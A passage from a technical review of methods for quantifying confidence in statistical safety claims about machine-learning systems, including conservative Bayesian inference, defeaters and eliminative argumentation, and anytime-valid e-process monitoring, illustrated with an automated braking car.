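Bayesian methods assign a probability distribution to the unknown failure rate. The prior is the distribution before the tests, and Bayes' rule combines it with the results to give the posterior. The posterior can support a statement that classical statistics cannot, such as that there is a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 0.001.

The difficulty is that few assessors can justify a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that choosing a convenient distribution adds assumptions nobody has defended, and that these strongly affect the result when tests produce few or no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based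 Systems*, asks the assessor only for what the evidence supports. For 3,000 encounters without a failure, it works as follows:

1. State the requirement: a failure rate of at most 0.001.
2. State the justified prior belief. Here the assessor is 90 per cent confident, before the tests, that the rate is at most 0.0001.
3. Among all priors that fit this statement, find the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the requirement. It puts the 90 per cent at exactly 0.0001, the allowed rate at which a clean test is least likely. It puts the other 10 per cent just above 0.001, where the network misses the requirement but has the best chance of passing the test.
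4. Calculate the chance of a clean test at each rate: 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.741 and 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.050.
5. Apply Bayes' rule: (0.9 × 0.741) / (0.9 × 0.741 + 0.1 × 0.050) = 0.993.

Worst-case confidence in the requirement has risen from 90 to 99.3 per cent. The table shows how much this depends on the prior belief.

| Prior confidence in 0.0001 | Worst-case confidence in 0.001 after 3,000 clean encounters | Clean encounters needed for 95% |
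|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.3% | 830 |
| 50% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 62% | 5,710 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

In the last row, the assessor cannot exclude a prior that puts all the probability just above 0.001, and no test result can give probability to a rate that had none in the prior. For tests to raise worst-case confidence, the prior belief must also concern a stricter rate than the requirement. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most 0.001, worst-case confidence stays at 90 per cent however many clean tests follow, because the worst prior puts the good and bad cases almost exactly at 0.001, where tests cannot distinguish them.

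An ordinary Bayesian might instead start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 3,000 encounters without a failure, this prior gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.001. But it assigns only a 0.01 per cent chance to rates below 0.0001. An assessor who could justify only that belief would have a worst-case confidence of 0.15 per cent in the 0.001 bound. The rest of the 95 per cent comes from the assumed shape of the prior.

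Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, agree that a prior in which the bad networks all fail at a rate just above 0.001 does not represent what the assessor believes. An assessor with evidence for more detailed beliefs can add them, for example as probabilities for several ranges of failure rate. As the ranges become finer, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

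The calculation still assumes that the test encounters were independent and representative. If the assessor is only 95 per cent sure of this after seeing the results, and gives no credit if the assumption fails, the 99.3 per cent falls to 94.3 per cent.

### The worst prior depends on the question

Salako and Muhammad describe the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute". Suppose the assessor keeps the same beliefs and the same 3,000 clean encounters, but asks for the probability that the next encounter fails. The worst prior for this question puts the doubtful 10 per cent at a failure rate of about 0.00045. A higher rate would make failure on the next encounter more likely, but the clean encounters are stronger evidence against it. The resulting worst-case probability is about 0.000113.

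Using the earlier prior for this question gives 0.000107, which is slightly too low. The opposite mistake is much worse, because with the doubtful cases at 0.00045, every possible network meets the 0.001 requirement and confidence is 100 per cent. Zhao and colleagues warn that careless attempts at conservatism can produce overoptimistic results in this way.

A single failure of the margin in the 3,000 encounters also changes the worst prior. The favourable 90 per cent moves to the lowest failure rate the assessor allows, since a nearly perfect network would almost never produce that failure. If the assessor allows a failure rate of zero, worst-case confidence in the 0.001 bound drops to zero. If the assessor can show that no such network fails less than once in a million encounters, that confidence is 15 per cent. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues include a floor on the failure rate. Their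 example for fatal accidents is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre can burst however good the software is.

### Correlated tests and automated cars

The tests may not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method with a model in which a failure on one demand can change the chance of failure on the next.

Passing a test can lower an assessor's confidence in a network if the failures they worry about come in bursts. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the network is good, with independent failures at a rate of 0.0001 per encounter. The other 10 per cent is the chance that it is a bad network with an overall failure rate of 0.001, which fails in bursts, perhaps while the sun is low, so that after one failure it has a 99 per cent chance of failing in the next encounter too. The bad network has a 97 per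 cent chance of passing 3,000 consecutive encounters, compared with 5 per cent if its failures were independent. The good network has only a 74 per cent chance, so passing all 3,000 lowers the assessor's confidence that the network is good from 90 to 87 per cent.

Salako and Zhao found the same effect more generally. Unless assessors are confident enough before testing starts, favourable results will eventually reduce their confidence. In some scenarios, a record with a few failures gives more confidence than one with none, which makes sense if isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in bursts. Assuming independence is sometimes still conservative, so it does not always invalidate a claim. Each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed.

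For automated cars, Zhao and colleagues compared their method with the classical one behind the RAND study's figure of 275 million miles. By the formula above, an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence in a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers would need about 69 million miles for 95 per cent confidence. With 50 per cent prior confidence, the assessor would need 273 million. If the requirement were one death in ten billion miles, even an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence in a rate 100 times lower would need 7.5 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets are too strict to verify in practice.

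Zhao and colleagues also considered disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the automated system. They argue against extrapolating the downward trend in disengagements to support safety claims, though companies can use the trend to plan their testing.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Other methods assign a numerical confidence to each claim in a safety case and combine these numbers to get confidence in the main claim. In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim has three parts, belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The usual way to calculate them from test results is to divide the number of successes, the number of failures and the constant 2 by their total. With 98 successes and 2 failures, belief is 98/102, or 0.96, and disbelief and uncertainty are 0.02 each. With 9 successes and 1 failure, uncertainty is 0.17. An assessor can also discount an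 opinion when its source is doubtful. If the assessor assigns 0.8 belief and 0.2 uncertainty to the claim that the labels are reliable, belief in the first example falls to 0.77 and uncertainty rises to 0.22.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use subjective logic to combine a performance measurement with secondary evidence, such as the size of the test set. In their experiments, single figures for common metrics tended to overstate performance. Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* illustrates the method with a detector whose measured recall (the share of objects it finds) is 98 per cent. Accounting for measurement uncertainty lowers the conservative estimate to 96 per cent, and also accounting for how well the model's confidence scores match its accuracy lowers it to about 95. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence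 updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same logic while a system is in use.

Dempster-Shafer theory also leaves room for ignorance. Suppose a test report assigns 0.7 to "the margin is adequate", 0.1 to "it is inadequate" and 0.2 to "it could be either". Belief in adequacy is then 0.7, and its plausibility, 1 minus the belief in inadequacy, is 0.9. If an independent simulation gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, Dempster's rule multiplies the figures for each pair of answers, discards the contradictory pairs and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Belief rises to 0.86 and plausibility to 0.93. The rule assumes the two sources are independent. Researchers disagree about how to treat conflicting evidence and have proposed many alternative rules.

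Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use ordinary probabilities in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. In Assurance 2.0, their method for building safety cases, reviewers estimate how likely each claim is to be true only after they have resolved specific objections and checked that the argument is logically sound. The calculation of confidence in a claim depends on how its sub-claims support it. The table combines three sub-claims with confidence levels of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, where doubt is 1 minus confidence.

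| How the sub-claims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and any dependence is possible | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Average | 0.85 |
| They cover the same concerns | Highest confidence | 0.90 |
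| They address all the concerns in independent ways | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

If testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code and a separate analysis gives 90 per cent, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, assuming the two methods are independent. If reviewers are only 90 per cent sure that the methods are independent enough, overall confidence is 0.995 × 0.9, or just under 90 per cent. Adding the second method has therefore not raised confidence above the 95 per cent from testing alone.

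Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the first two calculations for general use, because both give very low confidence in the main claim of any large argument. They keep the product for chains of premises that must all hold, such as the six behind the braking car's bound. Confidence of 95 per cent in each premise, given that the earlier ones hold, gives 74 per cent confidence in all six. Reaching 95 per cent overall would require about 99.1 per cent confidence in each.

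### Graydon and Holloway's critique

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed twelve ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, five used networks of conditional probabilities, and one used weighted averages. For nine of the twelve, Graydon and Holloway found examples where the method gave implausible answers.

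One Dempster-Shafer method rated an argument about 21 hazards acceptable even though the evidence about one hazard was almost worthless. Changing that evidence from good to bad lowered the score for the main claim only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the other evidence outweighed it. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled 19 of the well-managed hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the score fell to 0.08.

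Another method combined several factors, including whether the list of hazards was complete, to calculate confidence that a system was safe. Lowering confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in safety only from 90 to 86 per cent. In a third method, the score depended on whether records of the engineers' competence existed, so a hazard list by two engineers could score very highly even if their records showed they were incompetent.

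Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint is that there is little evidence the proposed methods work. Most proposals came with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. The best empirical support was an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts, and neither showed that the methods give correct answers. None of the proposals had a trustworthy source for the input numbers. They add that people may trust a precise figure more than an equally unproven judgement in words.

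Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these examples involve arguments that reviewers should reject before calculating anything. In Assurance 2.0, nobody would accept a claim with 0.1 per cent confidence as true, so the assessment would stop there. They also consider the relabelling examples contrived. If engineers divide one test campaign into ten, each part supports less confidence than the whole, so the total should not change much.

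The first reply works for glaring defects but less well for moderate ones. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an averaging example in which two sub-claims with 95 and 50 per cent confidence give 72.5 per cent overall. Replacing the stronger one with ten sub-claims at 95 per cent raises the result to 90.9 per cent. An assessor has to notice, without help from the formula, that the new sub-claims deserve lower figures. The reply also provides no data on whether the calculated confidence predicts which systems turn out to be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more modestly that the numbers help reviewers compare arguments and find weak points.

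Conservative Bayesian inference is less vulnerable to the counterexamples because it needs only a few input numbers and gives a true worst case if those numbers are right, though it still needs a source for them.

### Where a prior of 90 per cent could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems that passed similar checks proved safe after long use. For automated cars, they think the best source of confidence may be a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car. It could work without machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods.

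A track record strong enough to support 90 per cent is hard to collect. To show with 95 per cent statistical confidence that at least nine in ten such systems meet their goal, a manufacturer would need 29 earlier systems if all of them met it, or 46 if one did not. Each would need about 30,000 demands without a failure to support a rate of one in 10,000. The earlier systems must also be relevant to the new one, which is doubtful when developers change the network design and training data between products.

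Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. Strigini plans a report on airworthiness directives, the orders that require airlines to correct unsafe conditions found after certification. These records could show how often certified designs had dangerous flaws, although they would be less informative about flaws nobody has found.

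For a requirement of 0.001, an assessor could avoid much of the dispute by claiming less prior confidence. Lowering it from 90 to 50 per cent raises the number of clean encounters needed from 830 to 3,270, only slightly more than the 2,995 needed in the classical test. The same reduction adds far more testing when the requirement is stricter. At one failure in a billion demands, with the prior belief again about a rate ten times lower than the requirement, the number rises from 830 million to 3.3 billion.

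## Defeaters of statistical evidence

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the premises behind the braking car's bound hold. The engineers can do little with that figure until they know whether the remaining doubt is about wrong labels, a reused calibration set or changes in next year's traffic. Recording each doubt as a defeater gives them a specific question to investigate.

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. Its example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

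| Kind | What it attacks | Tweety | The braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin. | The margin fails five times in 1,000 new encounters. |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat. | Some of the recorded distances are wrong. |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is too young to. | The recorded distances are right, but they come from another city. |

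An undermining or undercutting defeater removes the support for a bound without making the bound false. For example, a margin calculated from wrong labels may still fail less than once in 1,000 encounters, but the engineers no longer have a good reason to believe that it does.

### Confidence from removing doubts

Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that a theory can be established by ruling out the reasons it might be false. Goodenough and his co-authors apply this idea to safety cases, in a method now called eliminative argumentation. Engineers list the reasons to doubt a claim and use evidence to remove them one at a time. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as the "absence of doubt".

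If the engineers have removed i of n doubts about a claim, their confidence in it is i|n, read as "i out of n". This is neither a fraction nor a probability. Confidence of 0|6 means only that nobody has removed any of the six doubts, not that the claim has zero probability of being true.

One example is the claim that a medical device's keypad has unambiguous markings, supported in part by logs that show no user errors. The logs may be inaccurate, the trials may be too few, and the users or the conditions of use may be untypical. Two more doubts concern an expert review of the design. Goodenough and colleagues treat four of the six doubts as removed, which gives 4|6. The remaining two, untypical users and untypical conditions, concern whether the trials were representative, and more error-free trials with the same users would not remove them.

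In this approach, a successful test counts as evidence only once someone can name the doubt it removes. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* adds a psychological reason to work this way. When engineers have to argue that their system is unsafe, their confirmation bias leads them to look for faults.

Goodenough and colleagues admit that anyone can keep inventing doubts. They stop adding doubts when no further one would be credible, and they point out that new information can overturn any safety case.

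### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Under *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), an argument is finished only when it is indefeasible, which means that its authors have dealt with every credible doubt that could change the decision. Some doubts may remain, provided that the authors know about them and have consciously accepted them.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out the logic. Every claim is true, false or unsupported. When a reviewer attaches a doubt to a claim, the claim becomes unsupported, and so does everything that depends on it, up to the main claim. The engineers then have three options:

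- They can refute the defeater. The claim regains its earlier status, and the defeater stays on file as a comment for later reviewers.
- They can confirm the defeater and change the argument or the system.
- They can accept it as a residual doubt, if the flaw is insignificant.

A confirmed defeater usually removes support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. Proof that the labels are unreliable, for instance, does not show that the margin fails too often. Evidence that contradicts the claim itself, such as too many failures in a test, does show that it is false.

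Engineers need a separate argument to justify accepting a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, ask them to combine the chance that they have misjudged the doubt with the worst consequence of misjudging it, and to show that the resulting risk is below a set threshold.

Assurance 2.0 also calls for each reasoning step to be deductive, so that true sub-claims guarantee the claim above them. A statistical claim can meet this standard by stating its own probability. "With 95 per cent confidence, the margin fails in at most 1 encounter in 1,000" follows deductively from the test results if the conditions of the binomial calculation hold. The claim then includes the sampling uncertainty, and reviewers can direct every other doubt at the conditions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate sampling uncertainty from doubts about the conditions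 in their argument templates for machine learning. They also took the templates to two workshops, where outside experts looked for defeaters.

Evidence enters the argument through two claims, one about what someone measured and one about what the measurement means. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The fuselage seemed to need armour most, but only because the count left out the aircraft that never came back. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft with heavy engine damage had not survived, and advised putting the armour where there were no holes. The braking car's engineers would make the same mistake if they scored only the pedestrians that the software detected.

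### A catalogue for a coverage bound

The table lists seven defeaters that a reviewer could attach to an evidence node that cites a coverage bound.

| Kind | Defeater | What would remove it | Doubt that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The margin fails in a cluster of encounters. | Finding the cause, changing the network or the domain, and recalibrating on new data | Causes too rare to have shown up yet |
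| Undermining | Some labels are wrong. | Measuring the distances again with a separate instrument | Errors common to both instruments |
| Undermining | The engineers used the calibration set to train or choose the network. | A new calibration set, or access records that show they did not | Near-copies of training images |
| Undermining | The engineers chose the threshold after seeing the results. | A dated plan, or a correction for every threshold they tried | Attempts that nobody recorded |
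| Undercutting | The network in the car differs from the one tested. | Running the calibration images on the car's own computer | Differences between individual cars |
| Undercutting | The bound counts the wrong event. | Tracing the braking decision back to the score, with undetected pedestrians counted as failures | Dangerous errors at other moments in the encounter |
| Undercutting | Traffic in service differs from the calibration encounters. | Random sampling from the streets where the car will drive | Changes after the sampling ended |

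Whether a cluster of failures rebuts the bound depends on its size. If the margin's true failure rate is one in 1,000 encounters, the chance of five or more failures in 1,000 new encounters is about 0.4 per cent, so five failures are strong evidence against the bound. The chance of two or more is 26 per cent, so two failures are only weak evidence against it. But if both occur when the sun is low, and only 20 of the 1,000 encounters had a low sun, they are good evidence that the margin is too small in those conditions, even if the overall failure rate is within the bound.

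The engineers can calculate how much larger the margin must be to allow for some kinds of reuse. Suppose they calibrated two networks on the same 4,999 encounters and kept the one with the smaller margin. To have 95 per cent confidence in whichever they keep, they need 97.5 per cent confidence in each. The second-largest score no longer qualifies, because it gives too small a margin for 4 per cent of calibration sets. They would have to use the largest score, which raises the margin from 3.4 to 4.3 metres.

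### One bound from start to finish

In a reliability example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper, an analyst infers a failure rate from a report that a system passed N tests. But an unreliable system could also pass N tests if it had enough attempts, so the analyst changes the measured claim to N successes in a row and no failures. Reviewers then ask whether the test procedure and the method of judging each result were sound, and whether the tested software was the actual software, and each question becomes a claim that needs evidence.

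For the braking car, the measured claim is that in 4,999 encounters, one overestimate exceeded 3.4 metres. The useful claim is that, with 95 per cent confidence, a 3.4-metre margin will fail in at most one future encounter in 1,000. Reviewers attach all seven defeaters, so the useful claim is initially unsupported.

Suppose three of the defeaters are easy to refute. The margin holds in all 1,000 new encounters, which would be very unlikely if its failure rate were five in 1,000. Access records show that nobody used the calibration set for anything else. A plan written before the test specifies the second-largest score as the margin.

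The test cars also carried a laser scanner, so the engineers use its data to measure every distance again and find one label that was 2.5 metres too long. The network had therefore overestimated that distance by 3.7 metres, not 1.2, and the defeater about labels is true. With two overestimates above 3.4 metres, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 0.0013, so the engineers follow their plan and move the margin to the new second-largest score, 3.7 metres.

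The scanner records also show that the software had detected every pedestrian by the time the controller had to decide, which refutes the defeater about the wrong event. The car's own computer adds 0.1 metres to every estimate, so the engineers recalculate the scores with its estimates, and the margin becomes 3.8 metres.

The engineers cannot refute the defeater about future traffic, so they must decide whether to accept it. With one score above the margin, the upper bound is 0.00095, which leaves only 0.00005 for anything else. If the margin failed in every unfamiliar encounter, such encounters could make up at most one in 20,000. If the engineers set the margin at the largest score, now 4.4 metres, the bound falls to 0.0006, and unfamiliar encounters could make up one in 2,500. The calculation would be the same whatever the scores were, so this does not amount to choosing a threshold after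 seeing the results.

Suppose traffic records show that earlier novelties, such as electric scooters, took more than a year to become that common. The engineers could then use the 4.4-metre margin for a year and accept the remaining doubt. The car would brake a metre earlier than they first planned, and they would record the reason in the safety case.

### Counting doubts and weighing them

The engineers have now dealt with six of the seven doubts, so their Baconian confidence is 6|7. The score would be the same whether the remaining doubt could add one in 100,000 to the failure rate or one in ten. It also depends on how they wrote the list. If they had split the doubt about labels into four, one per camera, they would have 9|10 from the same evidence. Goodenough and colleagues accept that the total matters little and direct attention to the remaining doubts, but someone still has to judge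 how serious those are.

A single probability reflects how strong the doubts are but can hide which one matters. For an assessor who is 90 per cent sure of the premises, the overall failure rate is 0.0109 whether the doubt concerns old labels, which the engineers can measure again, or next year's traffic, which they cannot measure yet.

The case for elimination is strongest where more evidence of the same kind would not help. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Passing a test of 2,995 encounters without a failure is about 15 times more likely for a network that fails once in 10,000 encounters than for one that fails once in 1,000. If every test encounter were a near-copy of a training image, however, both networks would pass, and the result would not help distinguish them. Counting successes would not reveal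 this problem, but an engineer who began with a list of doubts would have searched for copies.

The argument for using probability is that engineers seldom remove a doubt completely. The laser scanner makes errors too, and a network that fails on average twice in 1,000 encounters has a 14 per cent chance of passing 1,000 in a row. Engineers need at least a rough idea of how large each doubt is to decide which are small enough to ignore and which to work on next.

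Assurance 2.0 uses both approaches, addressing defeaters first and then probabilities. This order suits statistical evidence because a precise probability is worthless if it comes from a contaminated calibration set. But engineers cannot keep the two stages entirely separate. In the braking example, they could accept the doubt about traffic only after calculating how much of the permitted failure rate remained to cover it.

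### How well people and models find defeaters

Either approach fails if nobody identifies the relevant defeater, or if the next reviewer cannot follow the record of it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently, which makes them hard to audit. They drew up 16 criteria for a good record and turned them into a form with fields for what the defeater attacks, why it matters, who found it, when and where it arises, and how the engineers are handling it, including any residual risk.

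One completed card concerns a drone that must detect other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that combining several sensors adds redundancy, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors. The card gives the frequency as 15 per cent of 100 test missions and notes that the remedy is not available on every airframe. These details make the card far more useful to an assessor than a bare "unless the sensors disagree".

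Gohar and colleagues completed two cards as case studies and published twelve more, but they have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors list minor doubts and leave out serious ones. This would raise a Baconian score without making the system safer.

Language models can suggest additional defeaters. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5, now long out of date, the claims from safety cases for a protection system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider and a drone's battery. People had already found 123 defeaters for these cases. The model fully matched more than half of them and missed fewer than 15 per cent. It also suggested five useful new ones for the drone, including bird attacks, a real hazard.

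These figures do not penalise the model for its redundant and far-fetched suggestions. The model also struggled with defeaters that challenge an unstated assumption, such as whether a claim names the right signal to monitor. This weakness matters for coverage bounds because an author can cite one without mentioning the assumption of exchangeability. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 Turbo an average mark of 1.40 on a scale from 1 (correct) to 5, but its 22 questions mostly tested whether the model knew the rules of eliminative argumentation.

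Reviewers then have to judge the defeaters that the models generate. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 171 AI-generated defeaters for an adaptive cruise control system and the CERN system. Two safety experts had scored how well each defeater stated the flaw, its location and the reason for concern. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.024 to 0.442, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts agreed on how well the reason was stated in 42 of 75 cruise control defeaters, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

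Rohlinger and colleagues also trained a classifier to imitate the experts, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. But it learned from defeaters the experts agreed on, which are probably the easier ones, and matching two experts does not show that they were right. The paper also cites Graydon's objection that researchers have begun to treat hazards and failure conditions as defeaters, although these are not flaws in the reasoning. A general search for defeaters may therefore not replace ordinary safety analysis.

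A long list of defeaters also takes time to work through. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until every defeater has been dismissed or accepted, and proposes a way to decide which to address first.

Experiments on the network can reveal assumptions that reading the argument would miss. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) asked what must be true for a good test score to support a safety claim about a pedestrian detector. The test images must be able to reveal the relevant faults and must represent the domain. The score must also track performance in use and hold across the whole domain, including for failures with unknown causes.

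They then looked for counter-evidence. Using 383 test images, they studied ten internal features of the network that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. These features were active about 80 to 85 per cent of the time when that half was visible, and 5 to 25 per cent of the time when the researchers masked it.

This result does not show that the network misses people whose legs are hidden. Burton and colleagues chose features that respond to the lower body, so a drop was likely, and they measured activity inside the network, not missed pedestrians. The result is still a good undercutting defeater, because a high average score could hide a weakness with pedestrians behind parked cars. The braking car's engineers could extend the experiment by masking the feet in their calibration images. If the overestimates grew, the engineers would need a separate margin for pedestrians whose feet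 are hidden from the camera.

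## Updating statistical claims with data from operation

Once the braking car is on sale, its engineers will want to check their claims against the new data that arrives every day. An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a single check, planned in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is just over 0.001, so that a claim of 0.001 or less is false. A test of 2,995 encounters would pass the network about 5 per cent of the time. If the network fails once in that test, the engineers might extend it to about 4,740 encounters, where one failure is acceptable, then to 6,290 with two failures and 7,750 with three. Each test has a 5 per cent error rate on its own, but the chance that the network passes at least one of the four is nearly 11 per cent, and it rises with each further extension.

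Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. It is hard to avoid with a deployed model because people may stop, audit or update the model at any time, as Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) note in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*.

### Evidence that allows repeated checks

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 no matter when one stops collecting data, so a large value is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

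Suppose the engineers want to reject the hypothesis that the margin fails at least once in 1,000 encounters, and they hope that the true rate is one in 10,000. After each encounter, they multiply the evidence by the probability of what happened at the lower rate, divided by its probability at the higher rate:

- If the margin holds, they multiply by 0.9999 / 0.999, or about 1.0009.
- If it fails, they multiply by 0.0001 / 0.001, or 0.1.

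The expected multiplier is 1 at a true rate of 0.001 and below 1 at any higher rate. At these rates, the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or losing game, where choosing when to stop cannot produce an expected profit.

Ville's inequality follows from this. Suppose the engineers stop as soon as the evidence reaches 20. If the hypothesis is true, the evidence's expected value when they stop is at most 1. If the evidence had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, those cases alone would make its expected value exceed 1. So the chance of a false rejection is at most 5 per cent, however often they check and however long they continue.

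Without a failure, the evidence reaches 20 after 3,327 encounters, 11 per cent more than the 2,995 in the fixed plan. One failure divides the evidence by ten, so the engineers then need about 5,884 encounters in total. In exchange for the longer test, they can continue after a failure. A network that fails once in 10,000 encounters is ten times better than required, but it has a 26 per cent chance of not passing the fixed plan. With the e-process it eventually passes, after about 4,470 encounters on average.

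The engineers must choose the lower rate before they see the data, and a poor choice can make the evidence shrink even when the network meets the target. If they choose 0.0001 and the true rate is 0.0005, the evidence tends to shrink because failures are more common than the chosen rate predicts. Polson and colleagues prove that an average of several e-processes is also an e-process, so the engineers could average a test aimed at 0.0001 with one aimed at 0.0005. The average reaches 20 after about 3,880 encounters without a failure.

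A confidence sequence extends this idea from a yes-or-no test to a bound that is updated after every encounter. With 95 per cent confidence, all the bounds are true at once. To build the sequence, the engineers run an e-process against every possible failure rate and keep the rates for which it has never reached 20. With the lower rate set at 0.0001, the upper bound after n encounters without a failure is roughly 3/n + 0.0001. After 10,000 such encounters it is 0.0004, compared with 0.0003 for a single planned check.

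### Watching for change

The same kind of bet can test whether traffic still resembles the calibration data. A conformal test martingale ranks each new error among the earlier ones. If the encounters are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so betting on the ranks should gain nothing on average. The engineers might multiply their evidence by 1.5 when an error ranks in the larger half and by 0.5 otherwise. If a change in traffic puts three-quarters of the errors in the larger half, the evidence reaches 20 after about 25 encounters.

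Such a change may be harmless, because errors can grow by a few centimetres without any of them exceeding the margin. To detect a harmful change, the engineers can test the failure rate. If it doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, an e-process designed for that change needs roughly 8,000 encounters to detect it, including about 16 failures. A hundred cars that each have four encounters an hour would reach that number in 20 hours, but to identify the failures they would need a second sensor that measures the true distance.

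In many applications, the true outcome becomes known only much later. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) studied card fraud, where a bank may learn only after days or months which payments were fraudulent. He altered a data set of about 590,000 transactions to simulate drift and hid the labels for 30 to 180 days. Monitors that used no labels detected every change in the kinds of transaction but missed every change in which the transactions looked the same and a different share were fraudulent. No method can detect that second kind of change from the inputs alone. Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's confidence scores, but drift can make those scores unreliable, and the estimate is then usually too high.

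A knocked camera could cause a similar problem in the braking car. The images would look ordinary, but the same image would correspond to a different distance. The engineers would need true distances from at least some cars in service to notice the change.

Instead of raising an alarm, the software can adjust the margin. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a way to do this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. After each encounter, it updates the error level that it uses to set the margin:

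new level = old level + γ × (target − miss),

where a miss counts as 1, a success as 0, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the level, which widens the margin, and successes slowly narrow it again. Over T encounters, the share of misses differs from the target by at most about 1/(γT), even if traffic changes in an arbitrary way.

This guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate, so all the misses could come in one snowstorm. It is also little use for strict targets. With a step size of 0.005 and a target of 0.001, it keeps the average below 0.002 only after about 200,000 encounters. A single miss would also make the level negative, and the margin would then be infinite for about the next 840 encounters, during which the car could not drive normally.

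In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use an e-process to check a different kind of safety claim. A barrier certificate assigns a danger score to every state of a system. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average never rises from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, a system that starts with a score of 0.02 has at most a 2 per cent chance of ever becoming unsafe. If a network learned the score from data, however, the score may rise on average in new surroundings, such as a warehouse with a new floor plan.

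The monitor multiplies its evidence by 1 + λ × (change in score) at each step, choosing λ based on the run so far. Suppose λ is 5 and the score starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.05 at every step. Each step multiplies the evidence by 1.25, so it passes 20 after 14 steps, when the score is 0.8. The system is still safe at that point, but the score is only four steps from 1.

The guarantee limits false alarms to 5 per cent of runs, so a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day could still have 50 false alarms daily. It does not limit how many real problems the monitor misses. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm means the certificate has lost statistical support, not that the system is about to become unsafe. When they paired the monitor with an automatic intervention on a learned robot controller, unsafe runs became less frequent. The checks took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

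### Growing a fleet in stages

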